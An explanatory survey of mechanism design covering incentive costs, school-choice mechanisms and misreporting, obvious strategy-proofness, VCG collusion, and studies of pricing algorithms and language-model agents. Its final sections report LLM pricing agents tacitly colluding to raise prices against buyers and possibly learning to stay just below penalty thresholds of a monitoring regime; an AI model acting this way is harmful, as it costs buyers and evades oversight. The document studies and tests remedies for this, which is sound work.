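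### The cheapest incentive may not be the best

Designers often try to secure cooperation at the lowest possible cost, which is not the same as maximising welfare, because a payment from one person to another is not a loss in itself. If an institution pays Bill and Rose just over 1 each to give away their caps, both give, and the caps are worth a total of 4 to them instead of 2. The rewards they receive equal what the institution spends, so total welfare doubles.

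If half of the institution's spending is lost in administration, it must spend 4 to deliver rewards of 2. Bill and Rose then both cooperate and receive 4 from the caps and 2 in rewards, but net welfare is 4 + 2 − 4 = 2, the same as without the scheme.

*Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) compares minimising an institution's spending with maximising social welfare, using simulations of 10,000 agents on a square grid. Each agent played a prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours, then copied the strategy of its highest-scoring neighbour. The institution rewarded cooperators who had few cooperating neighbours. In one version, among the rewards that kept more than 90% of agents cooperating, total spending was lowest at about 2.6 per recipient, while welfare was highest at about 3.0.

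They also analysed populations in which anyone can meet anyone else. When rewards reach recipients in full and agents respond strongly enough to payoffs, the cheapest rewards can also be the best for welfare. When part of the spending is lost, the cheapest and best rewards differ slightly. When each unit spent delivers more than one unit of payoff, welfare rises without limit as rewards increase. This last result assumes that spending creates value by itself, so it does not justify unlimited subsidies for cooperation.

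It is less clear how much welfare is lost. Nguyen and colleagues rescaled the grid results to run from 0 to 1, so comparing rewards of 2.6 and 3.0 does not show how much welfare is lost under the cheaper scheme. Their formula for mixed populations also counts welfare only while cooperators and defectors coexist, so it leaves out the period after everyone has started to cooperate. A planner comparing real schemes would need to include that period, because most of the benefit may arrive then.

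## Checking whether redesigned rules work with real participants

The mechanisms in the previous section work as intended only if participants behave as the designer assumed. School choice offers some of the best evidence on whether they do. Many cities ask families to rank schools and then assign places by a fixed procedure. Economists have surveyed the families and tested the procedures in laboratories.

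### The Boston mechanism and deferred acceptance

Suppose Ivy, Joe and Kim are applying to three schools, Hill, Lake and Moor, which have one place each.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ivy's preferences** | Hill | Lake | Moor |
| **Joe's preferences** | Hill | Lake | Moor |
| **Kim's preferences** | Lake | Hill | Moor |
| **Hill's priorities** | Ivy | Joe | Kim |
| **Lake's priorities** | Joe | Kim | Ivy |

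Under the Boston mechanism, all pupils first apply to the school at the top of their list. Each school accepts applicants in order of priority until it is full. Rejected pupils then apply to the second school on their list, which can offer only the places it has left, and so on. The procedure is also known as immediate acceptance because, as *Multi-District School Choice* (2024) explains, every acceptance is permanent. If all three pupils report honestly:

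1. Ivy and Joe apply to Hill, which accepts Ivy. Kim applies to Lake and gets in.
2. Joe applies to Lake, which is full.
3. Joe goes to Moor.

Joe had priority over Kim at Lake, but lost the place by ranking Lake second. If he ranks it first, Lake accepts him and rejects Kim, who ends up at Moor because Hill has already taken Ivy. Joe gains by misreporting, and Kim, who reported honestly, is worse off.

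Under deferred acceptance, schools accept pupils only provisionally until the procedure ends:

1. Hill provisionally accepts Ivy and rejects Joe. Lake provisionally accepts Kim.
2. Joe applies to Lake, which takes him and rejects Kim.
3. Kim applies to Hill, which keeps Ivy.
4. Kim goes to Moor.

Joe now gets Lake by reporting honestly, and no pupil can gain by misreporting. But even when everyone is honest, deferred acceptance can leave pupils worse off than they could be. Suppose Ivy likes Lake best, Joe and Kim like Hill best, and all three like Moor least. From highest to lowest, Hill's priorities are Ivy, Kim, Joe, and Lake's are Joe, Ivy, Kim. Kim displaces Joe at Hill, Joe displaces Ivy at Lake, and Ivy displaces Kim at Hill. Kim ends up at Moor, Ivy at Hill and Joe at Lake, though Ivy and Joe would both prefer to swap.

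### The case for Boston

*Trade-offs in School Choice* (2014) attributes the Boston mechanism's popularity to the intuitive way it tries to give as many pupils as possible one of their top choices. Atila Abdulkadiroğlu, Yeon-Koo Che and Yosuke Yasuda gave another argument for the mechanism in 2011, that it reflects how strongly pupils want a school. Suppose all three pupils prefer Hill to Lake and Lake to Moor, and the schools use a lottery instead of priorities.

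| | Hill | Lake | Moor |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Value to Ivy** | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| **Value to Joe** | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| **Value to Kim** | 7 | 5 | 0 |

Under deferred acceptance, all three submit the same list, so each has a one in three chance of each school and expects a payoff of 4, for a total of 12. Under Boston, Kim can rank Lake first and be sure of getting it, for a payoff of 5. Ivy and Joe then each have an even chance of Hill and expect 4.5. Nobody could gain by submitting a different list. The total is 14, and all three are better off than under deferred acceptance.

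This requires accurate beliefs about the competition. If Ivy and Joe both thought they had no chance at Hill and ranked Lake first, while Kim ranked Hill first, the total would be only 10. So which mechanism is better depends on what families know.

### What families in New Haven believed

In *Heterogeneous Beliefs and School Choice Mechanisms* (2020), Kapor, Neilson and Zimmerman measured those beliefs in New Haven, Connecticut. The city used the Boston mechanism in 2017 and a close variant in 2015. In simulations, switching between the two changed the placements of only about 1% of pupils. The researchers interviewed the parents or guardians of 417 pupils about to start high school. They asked about favourite schools and the chances of admission under hypothetical applications, then compared the estimated chances with those calculated from the city's records.

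The answers were wrong by 37 percentage points on average. Families were 12 points too pessimistic about schools they ranked first and 30 points too optimistic about schools they ranked second, so they greatly underestimated how much ranking a school lower reduces the chance of admission. When asked about this effect, 21% answered correctly, compared with the 33% expected from guessing among the three possible answers. Only 5% described the process as difficult.

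Thirty-two percent of the families who applied ranked a school other than their favourite first. Families were more likely to do this if they preferred their favourite only weakly, as the argument for Boston predicts. But about half of those who did made a clear mistake, because their favourite would have offered better odds of admission than the school they ranked first.

The interviews took place after families had learnt their placements, which could have biased their answers. Kapor and colleagues found little sign of this, and their welfare results barely changed when they used only the families who correctly remembered their first choice.

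### How assumed beliefs reversed the welfare comparison

To compare the mechanisms, Kapor and colleagues estimated a model in which each family submits the list a with the highest value of

Σⱼ p̃ⱼ(a) · (vⱼ + b).

Here p̃ⱼ(a) is the family's own estimate of its chance of getting into school j with that list, vⱼ is the value of a place there, and b is the benefit or cost of receiving any offer. The survey helped to separate beliefs from preferences, which is hard to do from applications alone because a family that avoids a school may either dislike it or think it has no chance of getting in.

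The researchers used families' beliefs about their chances of admission to predict applications, but used the true chances to calculate welfare. They expressed the results in miles, so a gain of one mile is worth as much to a family as having its school one mile closer.

| Change from New Haven's existing mechanism | Average welfare | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| **Deferred acceptance, using surveyed beliefs** | +3.9 miles | 2.3 to 7.6 |
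| **Existing mechanism, if beliefs became accurate** | +4.5 miles | 2.4 to 9.0 |
| **Deferred acceptance, if the analyst assumes beliefs were already accurate** | −1.8 miles | −6.2 to −0.5 |

An analyst without the survey would therefore have advised New Haven to keep a mechanism that left families worse off by the equivalent of 3.9 miles. As with Pigou's roads, assuming equilibrium misleads the analyst, in this case by making families' mistakes look like preferences. An arts school was the favourite of 19% of the surveyed families but came first on only 11% of applications. For an engineering school, the figures were 11% and 22%.

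The direction of the result is more certain than its size. In a simpler model that ignored whether families accepted their places, deferred acceptance raised welfare by 0.9 miles using the survey and lowered it by 0.2 miles without it. The gain is also an average, with about 40% of households better off and 30% unaffected, which leaves roughly 30% worse off.

Better information could in principle help slightly more than a new mechanism, but only if it removed nearly all the errors. Correcting only the misunderstanding about rank would gain about 1.7 miles. Most families had already used the district's information, and those who had were not noticeably better informed.

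Earlier studies that favoured Boston-style mechanisms had no data on beliefs. Nikhil Agarwal and Paulo Somaini estimated in 2018 that a switch to deferred acceptance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, would leave families worse off by the equivalent of 0.08 miles if their beliefs were accurate. Caterina Calsamiglia, Chao Fu and Maia Güell also favoured the Boston mechanism, using data from Barcelona and allowing for some families to follow a rule of thumb. Both conclusions may be right for cities where families are well informed, but a city would need a survey like New Haven's to know whether its families are.

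### Misreporting when honesty is safe

The estimate of 3.9 miles assumes that families report honestly under deferred acceptance, but people often misreport even when they cannot gain by it.

Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer (2020), in *The Limits of Incentives in Economic Matching Procedures*, found that some applicants to graduate psychology programmes in Israel misreported their preferences. The three had designed the admissions system, described in *Redesigning the Israeli Psychology Master's Match* (2017), and had chosen deferred acceptance partly because it is strategy-proof for applicants. Applicants could rank a place with funding separately from the same place without it. Many ranked the unfunded place higher, although the funding had no conditions and was a sign of ability. Weaker applicants were more likely to misreport.

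Parents often misreport their preferences in experiments. In *Experimental School Choice with Parents* (Freer, Klein and Ortega, 2026), 324 parents competed for school places in groups of 18, with £55 for anyone who got their top choice. Only 26% of parents ranked the schools honestly under deferred acceptance, compared with 22% of students, although 88% of all participants had passed a quiz on the rules. *School Choice with Appeals* (2026), an experiment with 1,022 participants, also found substantial misreporting under deferred acceptance.

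In second-price auctions, people tend to bid too much. Suppose a bidder values an item at 80 and bids 90. This makes no difference if the highest rival bid is below 80 or above 90. If the highest rival bid is 85, however, the bidder wins an item worth 80 and pays 85. If the item is worth 85 to that rival, total welfare also falls by 5. Because the mistake has no effect in most auctions, a bidder can repeat it many times before losing money.

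### Why people misreport, and what it costs

One explanation is confusion. The market design blog post *incentive compatibility is not enough* (2020) suggests this for the Israeli applicants. If people misunderstand the rules, some lose places they wanted and could have had, and a clearer explanation would raise welfare.

Another possibility is that applicants dislike disappointment. Economists call this expectations-based loss aversion, and two teams, Dreyfuss, Heffetz and Rabin in 2022 and Meisner and von Wangenheim in 2023, proposed it as a reason for misreporting. Suppose an applicant has a probability p of getting a funded place, which is worth g more than an unfunded one. Ranking it first gains pg on average. It also raises hopes. With probability 1 − p the applicant feels a disappointment proportional to pg, and with probability p a pleasant surprise proportional to (1 − p)g. The two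 average out to the same size, p(1 − p)g, but disappointment hurts more than the surprise pleases. If Λ measures the difference, the net benefit is

pg − Λp(1 − p)g,

which is positive only if Λ(1 − p) is below 1. When Λ is 1.25, an applicant should rank the funded place first only if p is above 20%. This would explain why weaker applicants misreport more.

The welfare conclusion then depends on whether the analyst counts disappointment. Suppose the funding is worth 10,000 and p is 10%. An applicant who doesn't rank it first gives up 1,000 on average. If disappointment counts, however, ranking it first would have left that applicant worse off by the equivalent of 125, so persuading them to do so would be a mistake.

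The misreport may also do the applicant no harm, because they would never have got the place. Freer and colleagues found that misreports under deferred acceptance rarely changed anyone's school. In one of Kapor and colleagues' simulations, families could list up to four schools and left out any where their chance of admission was below 5%. The average gain from deferred acceptance was 3.4 miles, almost the same as the 3.5 with honest lists. The gain was still 1.2 miles when three-quarters of families submitted the same applications as under the old mechanism, but it practically disappeared when all of them did.

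A low rate of honest reporting is therefore not in itself evidence of a large welfare loss. But it makes the submitted rankings a poor record of what people want, and an applicant who wrongly thinks a school is out of reach can still lose a place there by not ranking it.

Freer and colleagues also compared deferred acceptance with a mechanism that minimises the average rank of the schools pupils get. Parents misreported about as often under both. Deferred acceptance placed pupils at their 2.84th choice on average and never produced a Pareto-efficient outcome. The rank-minimising mechanism averaged 2.35, but half of the pupils missed a school they preferred while someone with lower priority got in. Under this mechanism, 6% of misreports also benefited the families who made them. A city that cares mainly about average rank might accept those drawbacks, at least until families learnt which misreports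 help.

### Obviously strategy-proof mechanisms

*Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Li, 2017) proposed a way to identify mechanisms in which people can easily see that honesty is safe. A strategy is obviously dominant if, whenever a player could first depart from it, even the best result they could hope for by departing is no better than the worst they could get by sticking to it. The player doesn't have to work out what each action would lead to for every choice the others might make.

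Suppose a bidder values an item at $10. In a second-price auction, bidding $11 might win the item for $2, while bidding $10 might win nothing. Because the best outcome of bidding $11 is better than the worst outcome of bidding $10, the honest bid is not obviously dominant. In an ascending auction, the price rises until only one bidder is left. At $6, a bidder who quits gets nothing, while one who stays and plans to quit at $10 gets nothing at worst. At $11, quitting gives zero and staying can only lose money. The right choice is obvious at every price, although both auctions would give the same result if everyone played correctly.

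Li tested this with 144 students in groups of four. Half the groups played each kind of auction. Groups then shared out four cash prizes in order of priority, either by submitting rankings in advance or by taking turns to pick. Both methods are strategy-proof, but only taking turns is obviously strategy-proof.

| Measure of error | Strategy-proof | Obviously strategy-proof |
|---|---|---|
| **Average error in auction price, rounds 1–5** | $8.04 | $3.19 |
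| **Average error in auction price, rounds 6–10** | $4.99 | $1.77 |
| **Prize games with a wrong outcome** | 36% | 7% |
| **Prize games with a wrong outcome, played once for 12 times the money** | 40% | 8% |

The errors in the second-price auction were large compared with the profit of about $4 that the winning bidder would have made with correct play. But they don't directly measure lost welfare, because welfare includes the seller's revenue and falls only if the item goes to someone other than the bidder who values it most. In the prize game, the four players' combined winnings were always the same, so whatever one player lost through a mistake went to the others.

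Obvious strategy-proofness rules out some useful mechanisms, including top trading cycles. In that mechanism, each person owns an item and points to the owner of the item they like best, and everyone in a closed loop trades. Suppose Ana likes Bo's item best and Cy's second best. If she points to Bo, Bo and Cy may trade with each other and leave her with her own item. If she points to Cy instead, she may get Cy's item. Li proved that no obviously strategy-proof procedure can reproduce top trading cycles with three or more people. For some school priorities, no such procedure can reproduce deferred acceptance either.

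When an auctioneer sells several items, there may be no obviously strategy-proof mechanism that maximises total welfare. If the items are substitutes and bidders' values are independent, there is always one that achieves at least half of the maximum on average. A designer would therefore want to know how much of the improvement in play comes from obviousness.

Zhang (2026), in *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement*, argues that much of the ascending auction's advantage over the sealed-bid auction comes from breaking one hard decision into many small ones. At each price, the bidder only has to compare quitting now with quitting one step later. Zhang cites an experiment by Yves Breitmoser and Sebastian Schweighofer-Kodritsch in which people submitted sealed bids and then watched a rising price clock carry out their bids. The clock display alone removed about half of the difference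 in errors between sealed-bid and ascending auctions. Seeing rivals drop out accounted for almost 40%. Bidding live, the feature that makes an ascending auction obviously strategy-proof, accounted for only 12%, which was not statistically significant.

Zhang acknowledges that people may have learnt from the clock's feedback instead of making these small comparisons. Either way, a designer may be able to get much of the benefit by changing how a mechanism looks, without giving up any outcomes it can produce.

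### Trials of better explanations

People can learn how a mechanism works without learning that honesty is safe. In *Describing Deferred Acceptance and Strategyproofness to Participants*, Gonczarowski, Heffetz and colleagues (2024) trained 542 people, each with one of five descriptions. Of those given a standard explanation of deferred acceptance, 76% could work out their own result correctly at the first attempt. But this group scored only 56% on questions about whether misreporting could help, compared with 54% for people who had learnt almost nothing about the rules.

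The most successful description left out the procedure. People read that the others' reports determine which prizes are available to them, and that they get whichever of these they ranked highest. Their score rose to 71%, but they ranked prizes honestly only 59% of the time, compared with 48% for those with almost no information. People who scored above about 75% to 80% ranked honestly much more often, mostly 80% to 100% of the time. A modest improvement in average understanding may therefore do little to increase honest ranking if few people cross that threshold.

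A short explanation worked much better in a trial with language models. In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) had four older models rank schools under deferred acceptance. On average, the models put 4.2% of school pairs in the wrong order. Adding an explanation that a rejected application moves on to the next choice reduced this to 0.2%. Prompts to plan through the rounds or think about other participants' beliefs made play worse overall. More capable models already played almost perfectly, so they had little to gain.

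The wording of the options can also matter. *Lies, Labels, and Mechanisms* (2026) tested mechanisms in which beginners could gain by posing as experts. When this required an explicit lie, beginners did so 40 to 45 percentage points less often. But in the simpler mechanism, the workers' combined earnings fell by $1.01 while the person assigning the work gained $0.90, so greater honesty shifted money between them without increasing the total.

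Families still have to decide which schools to consider, even when they understand the mechanism perfectly. *Smart Matching Platforms and Heterogeneous Beliefs in Centralized School Choice*, by Arteaga, Kapor and colleagues, shows that beliefs about admission chances affect that search under strategy-proof rules too. It also found that live feedback on their chances helped families search more effectively, so this advice remains useful after a city has adopted deferred acceptance.

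### Collusion in VCG auctions

The discussion so far covers people acting alone, but bidders in a VCG auction can also collude, just as the residents in the previous section could when deciding on a shared project.

Suppose a grid operator needs 800 megawatts. One large producer can supply all of it at a cost of $500, and two small producers can each supply half at a cost of $300. In a VCG auction to buy power, the operator pays each winner the lowest total bid that would meet the demand without that winner, minus the other winners' bids. If every producer bids its true cost, the large producer wins and receives $600.

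If the small producers both bid $100, together they undercut the large one, and each receives 500 − 100 = $400. They make a joint profit of $200, as two colluding losers do in an example from *Designing Coalition-Proof Reverse Auctions over Continuous Goods* (2017). The operator pays $800 instead of $600, and the power costs $600 to produce instead of $500, so $100 of welfare is lost. Neither small producer would bid $100 alone, because if the other bid honestly, it would receive only $200 for power that cost it $300. But once both bid $100, neither can gain by changing its bid, so they don't need an enforceable agreement.

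The trick works because each small producer is useful only if the other also sells. *On the theory and applications of mechanism design and coalitional games* (2020) proves that losing bidders cannot profit from colluding if an extra bidder always saves the buyer less when more others take part. The same condition prevents a single losing bidder from profiting by bidding under several names. Before choosing VCG, an operator can check whether the costs and network limits of its own market meet this condition.

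The condition does not stop winners from colluding. Suppose three people value a painting at 100, 90 and 40. If they all bid honestly in a second-price auction, the first wins and pays 90. If the second agrees to stay out in return for a share of the savings, the first pays 40. The seller receives 50 less, but the painting still goes to the person who values it most.

*Collusion-proof Auction Design using Side Information* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for VCG auctions of several items. Colluders do not win more items than they would by bidding honestly, and neither they nor the other bidders end up worse off. If bidders' values are independent draws from the same distribution, welfare falls substantially only when the colluding group is large. A public authority that mainly wants the items to go to the bidders who value them most can therefore tolerate small groups of this kind, but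 one that relies on the revenue cannot.

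## Judging markets in which algorithms set prices and bids

The players in a game are not always the whole population. Suppose two sellers offer the same good, each can produce any amount at a cost of 2 per unit, and buyers buy 10 − P units when the lower price is P. Buyers' surplus is the most they would pay for those units minus what they actually pay.

| Price | Units sold | Buyers' surplus | Sellers' profit | Total surplus |
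|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 8 | 32 | 0 | 32 |
| **6** | 4 | 8 | 16 | 24 |

At the higher price, the sellers gain 16 and buyers lose 24, so the population loses 8. An analyst who counted only the sellers' payoffs would record a gain. Bill and Rose's cooperation in swapping caps raised total welfare because it affected nobody else, but cooperation between these sellers lowers it because buyers lose more than the sellers gain.

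If both sellers charge 6, each earns 8. A seller who charged 5.99 would take the whole market and earn almost 16, and this kind of undercutting is how competition normally brings prices down. Sellers who meet repeatedly may still keep prices high if each expects a cut to start a price war. Under the folk theorem, patient sellers can do this in equilibrium. Economists and competition authorities want to know whether pricing software reaches such an equilibrium without anyone instructing it to.

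### Q-learning

The best-known early evidence comes from Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. They studied Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table with a row for each situation and a column for each action. Each entry estimates the total profit, now and later, from taking that action in that situation. After every choice, the algorithm updates one entry:

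new entry = (1 − α) × old entry + α × [profit + δ × best entry in the next situation].

Here α is the speed of learning and δ is patience. Suppose α is 0.15, δ is 0.95, the old entry is 5, the profit is 0.3 and the best entry in the next situation is 5.2. The bracket is then 5.24 and the new entry is 5.036. If a price cut earns a lot today but leads to a situation with low entries, the entry for that price cut falls. The algorithm can therefore learn, without any model of its rival, that undercutting doesn't pay. It usually picks the price with the highest entry but sometimes tries a random one, less often as time passes.

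In the main experiment, two algorithms sold similar but not identical products that cost 1 to make. The Nash equilibrium price of a single round is about 1.47, and a monopolist who owned both firms would charge about 1.92. Each algorithm chose among 15 prices based only on the two prices from the previous period, so its table had 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings. Each session normally ran until neither algorithm's preferred choices had changed for 100,000 periods.

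The algorithms' profit gain was between 0.7 and 0.9, on a scale where 0 is the profit at the single-round equilibrium and 1 is full monopoly profit. When one algorithm cut its price, the other punished it with low prices for a limited time, and both then gradually returned to the earlier level. Collusion was weaker with three or four sellers but still substantial.

Under the study's demand formula, a move from the single-round equilibrium to the monopoly price would reduce buyers' surplus by 54%. Sellers would gain about three-fifths of what buyers lost, and the rest would disappear, so total surplus would fall by 14%.

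### Collusion or failure to learn

The algorithms took an average of 850,000 periods to settle with mid-range settings, which is more than 2,300 years at one price a day or about 19 months at one price a minute. Calvano and colleagues accept that the time scale is an open issue, but they note that prices start to rise much earlier.

A second objection is that the algorithms may be setting high prices by mistake. In 2008, Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak found that Q-learning firms restricted output even more when they had no memory of past actions. A firm without memory cannot punish its rivals, so this could not have been collusion as economists define it. Later researchers, including Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin in 2023, showed that algorithms that explore too little can settle on prices that only look collusive.

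Calvano and colleagues had tested for this in their own design. Without memory, their algorithms earned only slightly more than the coarse list of prices would explain. When they lowered δ to 0.35, the profit gain fell from over 80% to 16%. In about half of the sessions in the setting they examined most closely, each algorithm ended up playing a best reply to the other along the path of prices they followed. The average loss from imperfect replies was 0.2%. These checks make simple failure an unlikely explanation for that experiment's results, but they don't cover other algorithms or shorter training.

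Buyers pay the same high price whether pricing software sustains collusion or misses profitable price cuts. The difference matters for forecasting, because a firm has reason to replace software that misses such cuts, whereas better software might sustain collusion more effectively.

Other learning algorithms are often much better for buyers. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) paired seven standard algorithms in a market where the cheaper seller gets every customer. After ten million periods, prices were competitive in 20 of the 21 pairings without UCB, an algorithm that favours actions whose payoffs are still uncertain, and in 5 of the 7 pairings with it. When two copies of UCB competed, prices stayed near the ceiling.

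Regret helps explain the difference. If both sellers in the opening example always charge 6, each has a regret of almost 8 a period, because a slightly lower price would have captured the whole market. Low regret among sellers therefore protects buyers somewhat, but only low swap regret, a stricter condition, gives them a strong guarantee here. Bichler and colleagues explain that sellers without swap regret earn at most the margin of one price step in this market, while some coarse correlated equilibria have higher prices.

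### Petrol stations and other field evidence

Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations in a 2024 paper. They had no list of stations that used pricing software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how stations set prices. Where two stations competed locally, margins rose after both had adopted the software but not when only one had. This pattern is hard to explain if the software only helps a station judge demand, since a single adopter should then benefit too. But it doesn't show what the algorithms were doing, and any errors in identifying adopters would affect the estimates.

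Pricing software can raise prices without collusion. Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay found that when some sellers can change prices faster than others, all of the sellers' prices rise. Fisher (2025) reports some evidence that landlords' pricing software makes rents respond more to market conditions, which can lower rents in a downturn. A welfare estimate therefore has to cover good and bad years, and include people who buy from firms that never adopted the software.

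### Language models that set prices

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, avoid slow training because they are already trained. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put pairs of agents based on GPT-4 into the market that Calvano and colleagues had used. In each of 300 periods, an agent saw up to 100 periods of both firms' prices and its own sales and profits. It then set a price and wrote plans and insights for its next turn. The agents could not communicate, and nothing in their instructions suggested colluding.

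Fish and colleagues compared two sets of instructions, with 21 runs of each. Both made long-run profit the top priority. One added a warning against actions that undermine profitability, and the other added a reminder that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. Both led to prices above the single-round equilibrium, but prices were clearly higher with the warning, which brought profits close to the monopoly level. A firm could choose either wording without intending to affect competition.

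To find out why prices stayed high, the researchers reset runs to an earlier point and replaced the agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices. This is better evidence than the agents' own explanations, because the researchers changed the text and observed the effect. The main results also held with GPT-5.2, a much newer model, and in first-price auctions. As in the earlier painting example, collusion in these auctions mainly costs the seller money, and total welfare falls only if the wrong bidder wins or the item goes unsold.

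Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the pricing experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found that the wording of the instructions had the same effect, but prices were lower. With the first set of instructions, 76% of runs were above the single-round equilibrium price and about 5% were above the monopoly price. With the second, the average price was below the equilibrium price. The price levels that Fish and colleagues found therefore do not apply to every language model.

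### Markets with different models

Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, placed four firms in a market of this kind and varied which model ran each firm. The models were the cheapest from four companies, with reasoning at its lowest setting. Lee ran each combination 20 times, for 200 periods each time. With four firms, the single-round equilibrium price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05.

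| Models setting the four prices | Average price | Profit gain (0 = equilibrium, 1 = monopoly) | Buyers' surplus (0 = monopoly, 1 = equilibrium) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Four Gemini** | 2.29 | 0.72 | −0.19 |
| **Four Claude** | 1.91 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| **Four DeepSeek** | 1.51 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| **Four GPT** | 2.62 | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| **Two Gemini, two Claude** | 2.08 | 0.92 | −0.01 |
| **Two Gemini, two DeepSeek** | 1.82 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
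| **Two Claude, two DeepSeek** | 1.56 | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| **One of each** | 1.41 | 0.02 | 0.94 |

The four GPT firms earned less than they would at the competitive equilibrium because most of their prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove customers away. Buyers were worse off than under a cartel. A regulator who looked only at profits would have mistaken this for a competitive market.

In markets where different AI models set prices, the firms that kept prices high did not earn the most. Firms using Gemini always opened at 3.00. When two of them faced two firms using DeepSeek, the DeepSeek firms settled about six cents lower and earned more, and the Gemini firms seldom responded to a new undercut. A rule that holds the price leader responsible would therefore target the firms that gained less.

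Bichler and colleagues found that the same model can produce very different prices depending on what information it is given and how it sets prices. In one arrangement, each agent received the full history, including its rival's prices, and set a price every period. In the other, it received only a summary of its own results, and every 25 or 50 periods it chose probabilities from which software drew the prices. Demand in their main market was fixed up to a price ceiling, so higher prices moved money from buyers to sellers without reducing total surplus. Buyers kept 15% of the surplus in the first arrangement and 95% in the second.

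Further tests in a market like Calvano's showed that most of this difference came from differences in information. Asking for probabilities instead of a single price left prices at about the monopoly level, but hiding the rival's price and summarising the history each cut the excess over the competitive price by roughly half.

Sellers may want such agents even where prices stay low. Against four standard learning algorithms, agents of the second kind took 71% to 72% of the industry's profit over 2,000 periods, mostly by undercutting rivals that were still experimenting. Once several sellers use such agents, prices depend on how each seller has set up its own. The prices buyers pay when only one firm uses a language model may therefore be a poor guide to what they will pay after its rivals adopt one.

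### Why the studies disagree

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) concludes that collusion weakens when agents differ. Two patient agents set prices 22% above the single-round equilibrium. The gap fell to 10% when one agent's objective was current profit alone, and to 7% when one agent had no access to its rival's past prices. When a language model faced a Q-learning algorithm, prices were 2% to 8% above the competitive level.

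Lee found no clear average effect from mixing models. The average profit gain was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model markets, a difference that chance could easily explain. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) also found that pairs of different models colluded about as much as identical pairs. On a scale from 0 to 4, GPT-5 Mini paired with Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 3.6, while identical pairs of the two models averaged 2.9 and 2.8.

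The most likely explanation is that these studies varied different things. Keppo and colleagues changed an agent's goal or its information, which directly affects whether it can gain from a price cut or detect one. The other two studies changed which company's model set the price or quantity, but gave every agent the same goal and information. In Keppo and colleagues' study, a larger and a smaller version of one model still priced 21% above equilibrium, which fits this explanation. Encouraging firms to buy software from different suppliers may therefore do little if all the products use the same data and have the same goal.

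Findings on the number of sellers also appear to conflict. Keppo and colleagues report prices 36% above the competitive level with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five, while Lee's four-firm Claude and Gemini markets came close to monopoly profits. Part of the gap comes from the benchmark. Keppo and colleagues compared every price with 1.47, the equilibrium for two sellers, but the equilibrium price falls as sellers enter. Under their demand formula, it is about 1.33 for four sellers and 1.31 for five. Prices in their markets with four and five sellers were about 23% and 15% above those levels, so competition had not removed most of the markup. The remaining difference probably reflects the models, since Lee's four DeepSeek firms also had much lower prices.

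The evidence on particular mixtures of algorithms is weak. None of the gains or losses in Lee's two-model markets remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, and most of Bichler and colleagues' mixed markets were run only once. The rankings of models will also soon be out of date. The finding that goals, information and wording affect prices has more support, because several teams reached it with different models.

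### Remedies

Competition law mostly targets agreements between firms, and these algorithms involve none. Researchers have therefore tested changes to the algorithms' instructions, their payoffs or the market itself.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues studied two firms that each chose how much of two goods to produce. Without rules, the firms often divided the market, with each specialising in one good. The researchers compared this with a ban on collusion written into the agents' instructions, and with public rules that stated in advance what would trigger a warning, a fine or a suspension. Fines rose from 35% to 75% and then 100% of the round's profit, with a minimum of $200. Firms could regain good standing by changing their behaviour.

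| Remedy | Measure | Without remedy | With remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Written ban (Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues)** | Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44.4% |
| **Public rules with penalties (Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues)** | Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 5.6% |
| **Warning about monitoring (Garra)** | Price (0 = equilibrium, 1 = monopoly) | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| **Damages for overcharging (Garra)** | Price (0 = equilibrium, 1 = monopoly) | 0.57 | 0.08 |
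| **A third seller with random prices (Garra)** | Price (0 = equilibrium, 1 = monopoly) | 0.57 | −0.37 |

The public rules work by removing the gain from collusion. A penalty of S imposed with probability p deters collusion when pS is at least the extra profit from colluding. In the opening example, each seller gains 8 by sharing the monopoly profit. With a 40% chance of detection, the penalty would have to be at least 20. A fine of 35% of the profit would cost only 2.8 even if detection were certain, so the schedule has to escalate.

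Across 90 runs, the system issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, with at least one penalty in 81 runs. The measures that triggered penalties were similar to those that defined severe collusion, so some firms may have learnt to stay below the thresholds without competing much harder. The outcome measures market division and doesn't estimate what buyers gained.

Garra's results for damages come closer to that. The demand formula lets us convert each price in this experiment into welfare. If both firms charged the average price, the damages would raise buyers' surplus by about 41% and total surplus by about 5%, counting damages as a transfer. The agents were not told the formula for damages and saw only their reduced profits. These figures come from seven runs of one model, so the ranking of the remedies is more credible than the sizes of the effects.

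The third seller pushed prices below the equilibrium for its market, and Garra suggests this may be excessive. But the agents still charged an average of 1.33 for a product that cost 1 to make, so lower prices raised total surplus in the model, though real firms might also need to recover fixed costs.

Bans in the instructions had uneven effects. In the study by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, average collusion fell from 3.2 to 2.4 for Grok-4 Fast but rose from 2.9 to 3.6 for GPT-5 Mini. In Garra's experiment, the second set of instructions from Fish and colleagues lowered prices more than warning agents that they were being monitored. A regulator could test changes to instructions before relying on them, but would have to repeat the test when firms changed models.

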